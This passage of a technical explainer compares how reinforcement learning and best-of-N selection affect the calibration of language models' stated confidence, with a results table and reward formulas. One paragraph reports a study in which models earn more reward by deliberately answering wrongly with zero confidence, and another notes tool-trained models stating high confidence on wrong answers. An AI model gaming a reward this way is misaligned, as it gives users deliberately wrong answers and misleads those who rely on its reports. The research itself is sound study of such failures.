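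| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Training raised accuracy on all four tests. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference in confidence to the tools' feedback. A search nearly always finds something that looks like evidence, whereas a program can fail or return an impossible number. But 87% confidence is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

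### Selection and training at the same reward

In theory, selection and training can produce the same policy. Best-of-N and the tilted policy both keep the relative probabilities of equally scored responses, so with a pass-or-fail score they are identical on any question where they have the same accuracy. They then give the same answers with the same stated confidence. The policies can differ when scores are graded or training is imperfect.

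I found no experiment in the literature that directly compares the calibration of selected and trained policies at equal reward, though one may exist. Leng and colleagues compare a PPO-trained model with its starting point, not with best-of-N from that starting point, so their results don't show whether selection with the same reward model would have caused less overconfidence.

Best-of-N produces other candidates besides the winner, and their answers and scores help estimate how likely the winner is to be right. A single answer from a trained model comes without this information unless someone samples more answers.

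### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also target calibration directly. Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to give a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence $c$. If its answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is exactly $p$, and the reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains from being right more often.

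Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model may do better by answering wrongly on purpose if the squared error counts more than the reward for a right answer. For example, if the squared error counts double, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 even if it states its confidence accurately. It gets 0 if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of zero. This happened in their experiments with practical datasets, while rewards that satisfied their conditions resisted it.

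Xuan and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every right answer a higher reward than any wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Search agents trained this way had competitive accuracy and up to 68% lower calibration error than baseline methods. They also became better at assigning more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which would not happen if training only lowered every confidence by the same amount.

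Best-of-N could also use the same reward to select answers. If a verifier estimates that a response is right with probability $v$, and the response states confidence $c$, its expected reward is $v^2-(c-v)^2$. A response with $v = 0.70$ that states 95% confidence scores 0.43, while one with $v = 0.68$ that states 70% scores 0.46. Best-of-N would therefore choose the answer that the verifier rates slightly less likely to be right, because its stated confidence is closer to $v$. But the winner's $v$ is likely to be too high, so the verifier would still need recalibration on winners.
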